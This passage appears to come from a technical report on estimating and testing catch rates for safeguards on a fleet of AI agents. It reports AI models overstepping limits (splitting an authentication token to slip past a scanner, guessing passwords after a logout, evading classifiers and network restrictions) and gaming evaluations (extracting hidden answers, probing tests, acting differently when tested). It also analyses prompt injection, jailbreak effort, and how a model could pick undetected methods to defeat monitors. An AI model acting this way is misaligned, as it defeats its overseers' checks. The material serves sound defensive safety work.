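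If the fleet's second reviewer sits beside the first and sees the first verdict, it is reasonable to assume high dependence. The pair then catches 94.5% of the harmful actions flagged, instead of the 99% they would catch if their errors were independent. Even at low dependence, the formulas give a second check, however careful, at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing once the first has failed. The fuel company multiplied two operators' error rates of 1 in 1,000 to get 1 in a million. At low dependence, the result would have been about 1 in 20,000.

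When both reviewers have the same miss rate, these formulas are equivalent to the correlation formula with correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that Swain and Guttmann assigned these values without a documented basis and recommended revising them, but engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from student operators' errors on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate relies on only one or two joint failures, and the same person performed both actions in every pair, but these data still don't support assuming low dependence by default.

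Experiments on visual search suggest that a second reviewer should help most with lapses of attention, and least with harmful actions that look harmless to everyone. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When a display contained two kinds of target, they missed the same kind both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance.

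### What a random audit can do

A random audit of 1% of actions includes, on average, 1% of the harmful ones. Even if a perfect auditor reviews each sampled action before it is carried out, the audit reduces the number of harmful actions that get through by only 1%, from 4.2 a year to about 4.16. If the auditor reviews the actions afterwards, the audit prevents none of them. A fault tree should therefore credit this audit with a catch rate of at most 1%.

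The audit's value is in measurement, because its random sample includes harmful actions that no safeguard noticed. Each one the auditor finds represents about 100 across the whole fleet. If an unknown bypass were letting through 500 harmful actions a year, the audit would include about 5 of them, and the company would learn that its fault tree was badly wrong.

However, the audit can't confirm that the fleet is within its limit. At 4.2 harmful actions a year, its sample would include one about every 24 years. Even if 300 a year were getting through, a year's sample would have a 5% chance of containing none. The auditor also has to recognise the harmful actions in the sample, which are at least as rare as those any other reviewer looks for. An auditor who overlooks half of them will report half the true rate.

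The company can get more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. It could audit 20% of the actions that scored just below the monitor's threshold and far fewer of the rest. Each harmful action found in the first group would count as 5, since the auditor reads one in five of them. The company still has to sample some of the low-scoring actions, because harmful actions that the monitor doesn't recognize get low scores.

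### When the AI covers for the person

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people's weaknesses are a reason to add an imperfect AI check. People tire, overlook what they aren't looking for and grow used to small deviations, and software doesn't fail in those ways. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the pair catches 94%. If the person is tired and catches only 50%, the pair still catches 85%. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

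This calculation applies when either the person or the AI can stop the action. The fleet's monitor and reviewer work in series, so both have to succeed for the action to be stopped. The same two catch rates would then give 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% instead of 94%.

Anthropic's experiment provides data for both calculations. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, and both blocked 137. If either could stop a command, the pair would catch 89.6%. If both had to block it, they would catch 13%. When either can stop a command, the pair does better than the classifier or the testers alone, as Radpour predicts, but nearly all the benefit comes from adding the classifier to human review. Testers stopped only 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

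The 13% is probably too pessimistic for the fleet's reviewer, who knows that the monitor has found something suspicious, whereas the testers saw the dangerous command as one more routine request. But the comparison gives the company a reason to let the monitor block the clearest cases without asking anyone. Anthropic does this for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which its classifier is designed never to approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, one agent did something unauthorised in 52 of 120 test runs without an automatic gate, and in 6 of 120 with a gate that involved no human. The gate also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100.

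### Choosing a catch rate for the fleet's reviewer

None of these studies measured how well trained reviewers confirm flags when only 1 in 11,000 is real. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks. The company therefore needs to measure its own reviewers' performance, but nine real cases a year are too few for that.

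*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known failures into the stream of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planting one case among every 200 flags would give the fleet about 500 tests a year. It would also make harmful cases less rare in the stream, which might keep reviewers alert. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The measured catch rate holds only while the company keeps planting cases that reviewers can't tell from real ones.

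Until it has such results, the company would struggle to justify crediting reviewers with a catch rate above 50%. In the two approval experiments, people caught between 14% and 76% of unsafe actions, and the higher figure came from a test in which half the cases were malicious. With a reviewer at 50% and a monitor at 90%, their combined stage catches 45%. Refusal training and the classifier would then each have to catch 95.7% of demands instead of 90%, even if the stages' misses were independent. In a control analysis, the classifier would have to catch 99.8%.

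## When users or models try again and adapt

The calculations of the fleet's required catch rates have so far treated the estimate of 1,000 demands a year as fixed. But a user whose request fails can make another, and a blocked agent can try another route. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, and notes that the persistent ones "continuously test our safeguards". If the company only blocks such a source, it may soon face another attempt.

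### The chance of succeeding at least once

If every attempt has the same chance m of getting past all the safeguards, and attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ**

With a joint miss rate of 0.001, the chance is 1% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

Suppose the fleet's 1,000 demands come from 50 malicious users who each try 20 times a year. One harmful action gets through, as the limit allows. If the same users instead keep going until they succeed or have made 1,000 attempts each, about 32 of them succeed. The company should then expect about 3.2 severe incidents a year, 32 times its limit, even though every safeguard performs as specified. If the users never stopped trying, all 50 would eventually succeed, and a better catch rate would only delay them.

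### What follows a catch

The company can stop a source from trying again, for example by closing a user's account. Let b be the share of caught attempts that lead to removal. Each attempt then ends in success (probability m), in removal (probability (1 − m) × b) or in another attempt. Another attempt puts the source back where it started, so only the first two outcomes matter:

**chance of ever succeeding = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × b)**

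| Caught attempts that lead to removal | Chance of ever succeeding, joint miss rate 0.001 | Chance of ever succeeding, joint miss rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The company can tolerate one success a year among its 50 malicious users, or a 2% chance for each user. It can meet that limit with a joint miss rate of 0.001 if about 1 in 20 catches leads to the user's removal, or with a joint miss rate of 0.01 if half of catches do. A requirement for these users therefore has to state both the required catch rate and what happens after a catch.

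Removing users helps less, however, if they can come back under new accounts. If nine in ten do, only a tenth of removals last. With a joint miss rate of 0.01 and removal after half of all catches, a user's chance of ever succeeding then rises from 2% to 17%.

The company also can't close an account every time a monitor flags something, because only about 1 in 11,000 of the fleet's flags is real. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year and received 35,000 appeals. It also reports using warnings and suspensions. A milder response is to make the safeguards stricter for suspicious users, and OpenAI treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively. If the fleet's joint miss rate for a user fell from 0.01 to 0.001 after the first catch, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% if the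 rate stayed at 0.01.

### Attempts that are not alike

Real attempts vary in difficulty, so the chance of at least one success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if they were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

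Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain this pattern by giving each harmful request its own fixed chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large n, the share of requests that have never succeeded after n attempts is then roughly:

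share still unsuccessful ≈ C × n^(−α)

C and α are constants fitted to the test data, and α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. Each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unsuccessful share by the same factor. In The Decoder's figures, the share fell from 66% at 10 attempts to 37% at 100, so it would be about 21% at 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

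Their results also show that ranking threats by single-attempt success rates can put them in the wrong order. One attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. Similarly, a company that chose between two classifiers by their single-attempt miss rates could pick the one that misses more when attackers keep trying.

A source can also learn to target weak spots, where attempts succeed more often than average. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally difficult, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In those 13, about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the average, and a source that knew which scenarios they were could attack only those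 and expect the higher rate. The test favoured the attacker, which Anthropic had optimised on the same scenarios using earlier models. Real attackers rarely know the target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

### Requiring effort instead of a catch rate

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere describe a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They avoid setting a catch rate. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They use "attempt" to mean a whole project of more than two weeks, which may involve many requests, so this section calls it a "project" for clarity.

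The developer first measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each team member's results give an evasion-cost curve, which plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. A curve is more informative than an average because a method that works on one request may work on the next, which then takes far less time.

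The developer tests account bans separately. If the red team kept losing its accounts, it would have less time to look for weaknesses and its results would be erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore only tells team members when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team sets that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a working account again, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

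The next step is to estimate how long people would persist. The researchers call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, although the payment is in time. Experts also estimate the number of projects a year, the damage from a successful one, and the chance of success after a given time, both with an unprotected assistant and with none. The annual risk is:

risk = projects per year × damage per success × average chance of success

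The average is over the different lengths of time for which people persist. To include the safeguards, the model shifts the success curve for the unprotected assistant:

chance of success at time (r ÷ Q + E(r)) with safeguards = chance of success at time (r ÷ Q) without them

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a user would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Someone with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay getting those answers by E(r), and the person may give up first. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant, and it must stay below a threshold.

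Suppose 20 customers a year start trying to use the fleet for an attack that would count as a severe incident. The attack needs 100 harmful requests, and even then it works only one time in ten. Half of the people still trying give up every 50 days. The requests take 50 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds a day per request.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Severe incidents per year |
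|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the fleet | 200 | 1 in 16 | 0.125 |
| Fleet without safeguards | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Fleet with safeguards | 150 | 1 in 8 | 0.25 |

The uplift is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 severe incidents a year, above the limit of 0.1. To meet the limit, the safeguards together would have to add about 108 days instead of 100. The company can do this with a better classifier, slower account replacement or both.

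A catch rate still matters because it affects effort. If attempts are alike and the source has to replace its account after each removal, then:

average effort per success = (time per attempt + (1 − m) × b × time to replace an account) ÷ m

If the joint miss rate is 0.01, each attempt takes one minute and no users are removed, a user needs 100 minutes on average to succeed. Reducing the miss rate to 0.001 raises the average to about 17 hours. Keeping the miss rate at 0.01 but removing the user after half of all catches raises the average to 99 days if a new account takes two days to set up.

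### From an effort estimate to a safety case

The developer's main claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with three others: the assistant could add to the risk only by helping novices along the pathway the developer studied, the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold, and the safeguards stay in place.

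The second claim needs the most evidence. The test requests must represent what malicious users would ask, the red team must be at least as skilled and motivated as those users, and the assistant must behave in tests as it does in use. The developer also has to keep testing after release, because more people will then be looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with illustrative figures, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

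That month would be too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and the researchers leave such cases open. They also say that some of the model's assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of projects a year and a fixed order of requests, although a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The model's result depends heavily on how long people persist, which nobody can observe directly. If half of the fleet's malicious customers gave up every 100 days instead of every 50, the same safeguards would leave an uplift of 0.21, about twice the limit. The case covers novices, so it gives no assurance about the state-sponsored groups that Anthropic describes.

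Measuring the effort an attack takes reveals progress that a catch rate can miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a method that defeated each system's safeguards across many requests about biological misuse. The two methods worked about equally well, so a test of the finished methods would have rated the systems much the same. But the experts needed 10 minutes to find the method for one system and more than 7 hours for the other. The institute has found such a method for every system it has tested, so no developer could have claimed a high catch rate against these testers.

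Not every attacker has to spend seven hours of an expert's time, either. Once someone publishes a working method, others may need almost no time or effort to use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting the red team search the internet and buy methods from other people. Attackers can also automate their attempts, as Feng and colleagues point out, so a requirement in hours has to specify who is spending those hours and with which tools.

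### When the source is the model itself

Time is a poor unit for a misaligned model because it can make attempts around the clock with little effort. Its attempts may also be far from independent, because the fleet's agents are all copies of one model and may respond to similar situations in the same way.

Suppose 1% of the possible methods get past the safeguards one time in ten, and the rest never do. The average miss rate is then 0.001. The table gives the results of 1,000 attempts.

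| How the copies choose a method | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks one at random | 63% | 1 |
| All use the same random one | 1% | 1 |
| All use one that works | Almost 100% | 100 |

Shared behaviour makes a success less likely but concentrates the harm, because when a success does happen, 100 actions get through in the same year. The last row is much worse in both respects. A model that could tell which methods work would succeed a hundred times as often as the average miss rate predicts, with the same number of attempts. It might also make very few attempts and wait for good opportunities. Tests with frequent, indiscriminate attempts would then overstate the catch rate. In a November 2026 case study, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that the choice of attack policy, which governs such decisions in a test, can make evaluations of monitors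 misleading.

Shared behaviour also helps the company, because one catch is evidence about every copy. Even in the last row, the safeguards catch nine attempts in ten. If the company paused every copy at the first confirmed catch, about 0.1 harmful actions would get through on average instead of 100. If reviewers confirmed only half of the catches, the average would be about 0.2. Copies already running could add to this before the pause takes effect. If the company then restarted the same model after a small repair to the monitor, it would be in the same position as when a banned user opens a new account.

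A classifier that blocks an action but lets the agent carry on has a removal rate of zero. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Such behaviour need not come from misaligned aims, but the company running the fleet should still count an agent's repeated attempts after a block and set a limit at which the agent stops and a person investigates.

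### One strong barrier or several weak ones

Several weak barriers may protect less well than one strong one against a capable attacker. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an attacker above some level of skill can pass any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort, as when a state-level hacker faces consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software. More layers also make a system harder to understand and give an attacker more interactions between components to exploit.

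The number of attempts a source needs to get past the safeguards depends on what it can learn from its failures. Suppose the fleet has three independent barriers that each miss 1 attempt in 10. A source that has to pass all three at once, with no sign of which one stopped it, needs 1,000 attempts on average. If it can work on them one at a time, it needs about 30. A single barrier that misses 1 attempt in 100 would require 100, so the three barriers are ten times better than the single one in the first case and about three times worse in the second. The company therefore has a reason not to tell users which safeguard blocked them.

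OscarD also argues for using layers because even one that rarely stops an attack can delay it, increase the resources it takes, or warn the defender. Warnings can be valuable even if a weak monitor notices only 10% of attempts. If each detection leads to removal, the removal formula gives a source that needs 30 attempts a 96% chance of being removed before it succeeds. Another commenter, zeshen, objects that having several barriers doesn't justify making each one weaker. OscarD replies that defenders with a limited budget have to choose between strengthening one layer and adding another.

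The evidence suggests that combining different kinds of barrier does make attacks harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute, safeguards against biological misuse improved after several companies added new layers. Anthropic combines a check on the material an agent reads with a classifier on the actions it takes, and argues that an attack has to defeat each of them independently. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8 without these safeguards, and 0.08% with them. Anthropic gives only the combined result, so the test doesn't establish that the two layers fail independently. That claim is worth testing, because none of Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs did better under attack than its stronger member.

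For the few actions that could cause a catastrophe, the fleet's company can withhold the access they require, which is stronger protection than another classifier. If agents have no credentials for a power grid's controls, an attacker can't gain access by rewording a request and would have to breach a separate system first. Most of the fleet's work needs access to customers' data and tools, so the company has to rely on several imperfect barriers for that work.

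## Testing whether a safeguard meets its required catch rate

The company can run harmful cases through the fleet's safeguards and count how many get past. If none do, the safeguards may be good enough, or the test may have been too small to show that they aren't. The lower the miss rate the company wants evidence for, the more cases it needs to run.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of demands, and the test cases are independent random draws from those demands. The chance that it catches all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

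**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

For p = 0.1, n is 28.4, so the company needs 29 cases. A safeguard that misses 10% or more of demands would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time, so catching all 29 supports a miss rate below 0.1 at 95% confidence. The probability that the miss rate is below 0.1 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew about the safeguard before the test. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

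The table gives the number of cases for three of the fleet's requirements. The last two columns are for tests in which the company decides in advance to tolerate one or two misses.

| Miss rate to support | Where the fleet needs it | Cases, no misses | Cases, one miss | Cases, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Each of three independent stages | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.02 | Each of three stages with a beta factor of 0.05 | 149 | 236 | 313 |
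| 0.001 | All safeguards together | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The company has to choose the column before it starts testing. If it runs 29 cases, sees one miss and then adds 17 more to reach 46, a safeguard that misses 10% of demands has a 7% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

Small tests also fail safeguards that meet the requirement. A safeguard that misses 5% of demands, half of what the first row allows, has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 cases. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.4%. A team that expects to meet its requirement by a modest margin should therefore ask for a larger test that tolerates some misses.

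### Testing the parts and multiplying

Testing three stages separately at 29 cases each takes 87 cases, and multiplying their miss-rate limits gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This calculation assumes that the stages miss independently. Testing the assembled system to the same figure takes 2,995 cases, but it could reveal whether the stages miss the same demands. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards together let through about four times as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates predicted. Separate tests also can't find a tool that bypasses both the classifier and the monitor.

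The company could instead test each stage only on demands that got past the earlier ones. The overall miss rate is then exactly the product of the stages' miss rates. But this saves little testing, because if the first two stages each miss 10% of what reaches them, the company has to feed in about 2,900 demands for 29 to reach the third.

Testing the assembled system with 2,995 cases takes little human review, because the earlier safeguards stop most of the cases. If each safeguard misses 10% of what reaches it, about 300 cases get past refusal training and 30 get past the classifier. The monitor then flags 27 of those for the reviewer to judge. If the company plants one case per 200 flags, it could hide all 27 in about 20 days of ordinary work.

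### Carrying the uncertainty through

If the company multiplies separate results, it should not multiply only the best estimates. Suppose it tests three stages on 100 harmful cases each, each stage misses 6, and the misses are independent. The best estimate of the joint miss rate is 0.06³, or about 0.0002, which is about a fifth of the limit.

An upper confidence limit is more cautious. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. For 6 misses in 100 cases, it is 11.5%. But the company needs all three limits to hold at once, and three 5% risks of error could add up to 15%. It can split the 5% equally among the three stages and use a 98.3% limit for each, which is 13.2%. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.132³, or about 0.0023, and the fleet could have up to 0.23 severe incidents a year. That is more than twice the company's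 limit, even though the best estimate from the same 300 test cases is well within it.

This calculation is pessimistic, because all three stages are unlikely to have their worst plausible miss rates at once. A simulation can account for this by repeatedly drawing a miss rate for each stage from the range its test supports and multiplying the three draws. If every miss rate is assumed to have been equally likely before the tests, 95% of the products fall below about 0.0007, which is within the limit. The conclusion depends on the method, so the company should choose its method before it sees the results. Neither method corrects for stages that miss the same demands.

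### Rates too low to test

If the fleet's company only watched live traffic, it would need 30 years without a severe incident to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit of 0.1 a year. Testing is feasible because the company can create harmful cases and may be able to run thousands of them in hours. Testing its catastrophe limit of 1 miss in 5,000 demands would take about 15,000 cases, which is still possible.

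Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is too strict to verify by testing. That would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying constantly and 342 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software at such levels. Combining several less reliable programs doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take as much testing.

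Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. They judged that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

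By the same reasoning, if all we know about a fleet is that it has just passed its test of 2,995 demands without a joint miss, the chance of at least one joint miss in the next 1,000 is about 25%. Since 1,000 demands arrive in a year, the company should not be surprised if a harmful action gets through within a year of a perfect result.

### Published rates for one classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for auto mode, the feature of its coding agent Claude Code that decides whether an action may go ahead without a person's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first two, tools that can't change anything (such as file searches) and edits inside the user's project, run without a check. Everything else goes to a classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations,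 so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. The model reasons about an action at length only if the filter flags it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second step cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

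The table shows these results alongside those of two other tests. The dangerous commands come from Anthropic's August 2026 comparison with human testers. The ambiguous tasks come from an independent stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The last column assumes the cases in each test are independent of each other.

| Harmful cases | Number | Miss rate | 95% upper limit |
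|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | 13% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | 28% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% | 86% |

The highest miss rate is 14 times the lowest. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the test cases also differ greatly. A company that needed a 90% catch rate could accept the classifier based on the result in the first row but would have to reject it based on the result in the last.

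Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions in which the agent tried to be helpful and overstepped. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. A test made up of disguised attacks would not measure this weakness.

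The stress test focused on that weakness. It used 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was, how much the action could damage, and how risky it was. The agent produced 253 actions, of which 142 should have been blocked. besthub.dev's figures imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the classifier, because one of the earlier tiers let them through. A better classifier would not have stopped those 51, which were more than a third of the dangerous actions. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 that reached it, or 70%. The safeguard also wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions in the test, about 20%, compared with 0.4% in ordinary traffic.

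These labels came from another Claude model acting as a judge, with some human checking. People may reasonably disagree about what the user authorised in an ambiguous request, so the 81% depends partly on how strictly the judge read each request. Labelling matters even more at low miss rates. If a grader wrongly reports a miss in 1% of cases, a perfect system will appear to miss about 30 cases in a test of 2,995, and someone will have to check each one.

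### Attacks that were never demands

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on.

If the 720 runs were independent, the zero-failure rule would support a success rate below 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent cases and support a rate below about 4%. The fleet's company would have the same problem if it produced 2,995 test cases by rewording 60 ideas.

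The result also provides little evidence about auto mode. An average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it was needed to stop almost none of them.

The test is more informative about Auto-review, the corresponding feature in OpenAI's Codex. Without Auto-review, 137 of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (19.03%), compared with 42 (5.83%) when it was on. Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A competitor paid for the test, and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model, but the test compared results with and without the safeguard, which is necessary for calculating a catch rate.

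### Whether the test cases resemble real demands

A test measures a safeguard's miss rate only for demands like the ones in the test. In the earlier example, each of the fleet's stages misses 5% of easy demands and 30% of the hard fifth, or 10% overall. A test set in which only 1 case in 20 is hard would give 6.25%, and adding more cases in the same proportion would make the company more confident in the wrong figure. The company should test easy and hard demands separately and weight the results by their shares in real use. If the share of hard demands later doubles to 40%, it can recalculate the miss rate as 15% without retesting.

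The company may not know which kinds of demand it is leaving out. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include only actions that someone noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first step and to compare designs, which tends to make the miss rate lower on them than on new cases.

A test set that the developers never see avoids the second problem. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, and held back others for testing. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that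 the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Past incidents are closer to real use, but there are few of them. OpenAI describes one involving the long-running model that it paused during staff use. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Testing the scanner on complete tokens would not have revealed this weakness.

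OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. The replays could not reproduce every incident exactly, because the model doesn't always make the same choice twice. OpenAI had also designed the new safeguards with these incidents in mind, so catching them is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be.

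Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. Her method uses a reasoning model to search users' replies for signs that the AI did something wrong. The company running the fleet could use such a search to add new kinds of cases to its tests, but it would find only failures that users react to. It would miss, for example, an agent exposing a customer's records without the customer's knowledge.

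### Models that behave differently in tests

Refusal training is hard to test if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the fleet's model recognises 90% of test cases and never acts harmfully in those, but acts harmfully on 10% of all other demands. The test would show a miss rate of 1%, while the true rate in use would be 10%. More test cases of the same kind would not correct this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both this awareness of testing and whether results hold outside the test, and combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits.

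A control analysis gives refusal training no credit, so the test doesn't require the model to choose to misbehave. The company can insert harmful actions directly into the record, as Apollo did, and see whether the classifier and the monitor catch them. But someone has to write those actions, and a capable model might choose ones that are harder to catch.

Models can also exploit the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR found that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts. An agent in a safeguard test could similarly exploit the test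 environment without getting past the safeguard. The company needs to decide before the test whether that counts as a miss, since one or two disputed cases can change the result.

### Whether the tested version is the one in use

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to another version that METR calls "railfree". Testing both versions can be useful because a less restricted model may produce more of the harmful actions that runtime safeguards have to catch. But testers have to measure the catch rate of refusal training on the version that customers use.

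Safeguards also change. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results from Trajectory Labs, so the 5.83% was for a version already replaced. Users can also change a safeguard's settings. In auto mode, they can add trusted destinations, exceptions and rules that let particular tools skip the classifier. Anthropic disables the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any shell command, but acknowledges that its list of them can't be complete. If the fleet's company lets customers write exceptions, the miss rate it measured applies only to the settings it tested.

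Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a model without notifying the companies that build on it, which undermines the assumption that the tested system will stay fixed. The fleet's company could require a fixed version in its contract and record the version number with every test result.

### Misses in real traffic

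The most direct way to avoid these problems would be to measure misses in real use. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents and said it could not confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. Nobody knows whether each action in that traffic is harmful, so there is no list to compare with the monitor's flags.

OpenAI could make one comparison, with behaviour that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged everything they reported, as well as other behaviour. If there had been 30 such reports, the zero-failure rule would support a miss rate below about 10%, but only for behaviour that employees notice. The monitor may do worse on the behaviour that matters most, which is hard for both people and monitors to detect.

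OpenAI's October 2026 account of how it detects misalignment describes a broader programme of tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to evade the monitor. The tests can give a catch rate for known kinds of failure. Red-teaming can find new ways past the monitor, and the effort this takes is a useful measure, but the number of successful attacks does not show how often they would occur in real use.

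Only the audits can find misses in real traffic, but for harms as rare as the fleet's, a clean sample would have to cover about 300 million actions, or three years of work. Audits are more practical for milder, more common misbehaviour. A clean sample of 3,000 actions would support a rate below 1 in 1,000, if the auditors reliably recognise the misbehaviour.

### What a safety case would add

No single test is enough to show that a safeguard meets its required catch rate, so a developer has to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case organizes that evidence, and Lee and colleagues describe a common form with claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. For the fleet, the claim might be that the joint miss rate is below 0.001, and the evidence might be a test of 2,995 demands without a joint miss. The argument would have to show that those demands resemble real ones, that the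 graders' verdicts are reliable and that the tested version is the one in use. A reviewer could dispute any of these points without rejecting the arithmetic.

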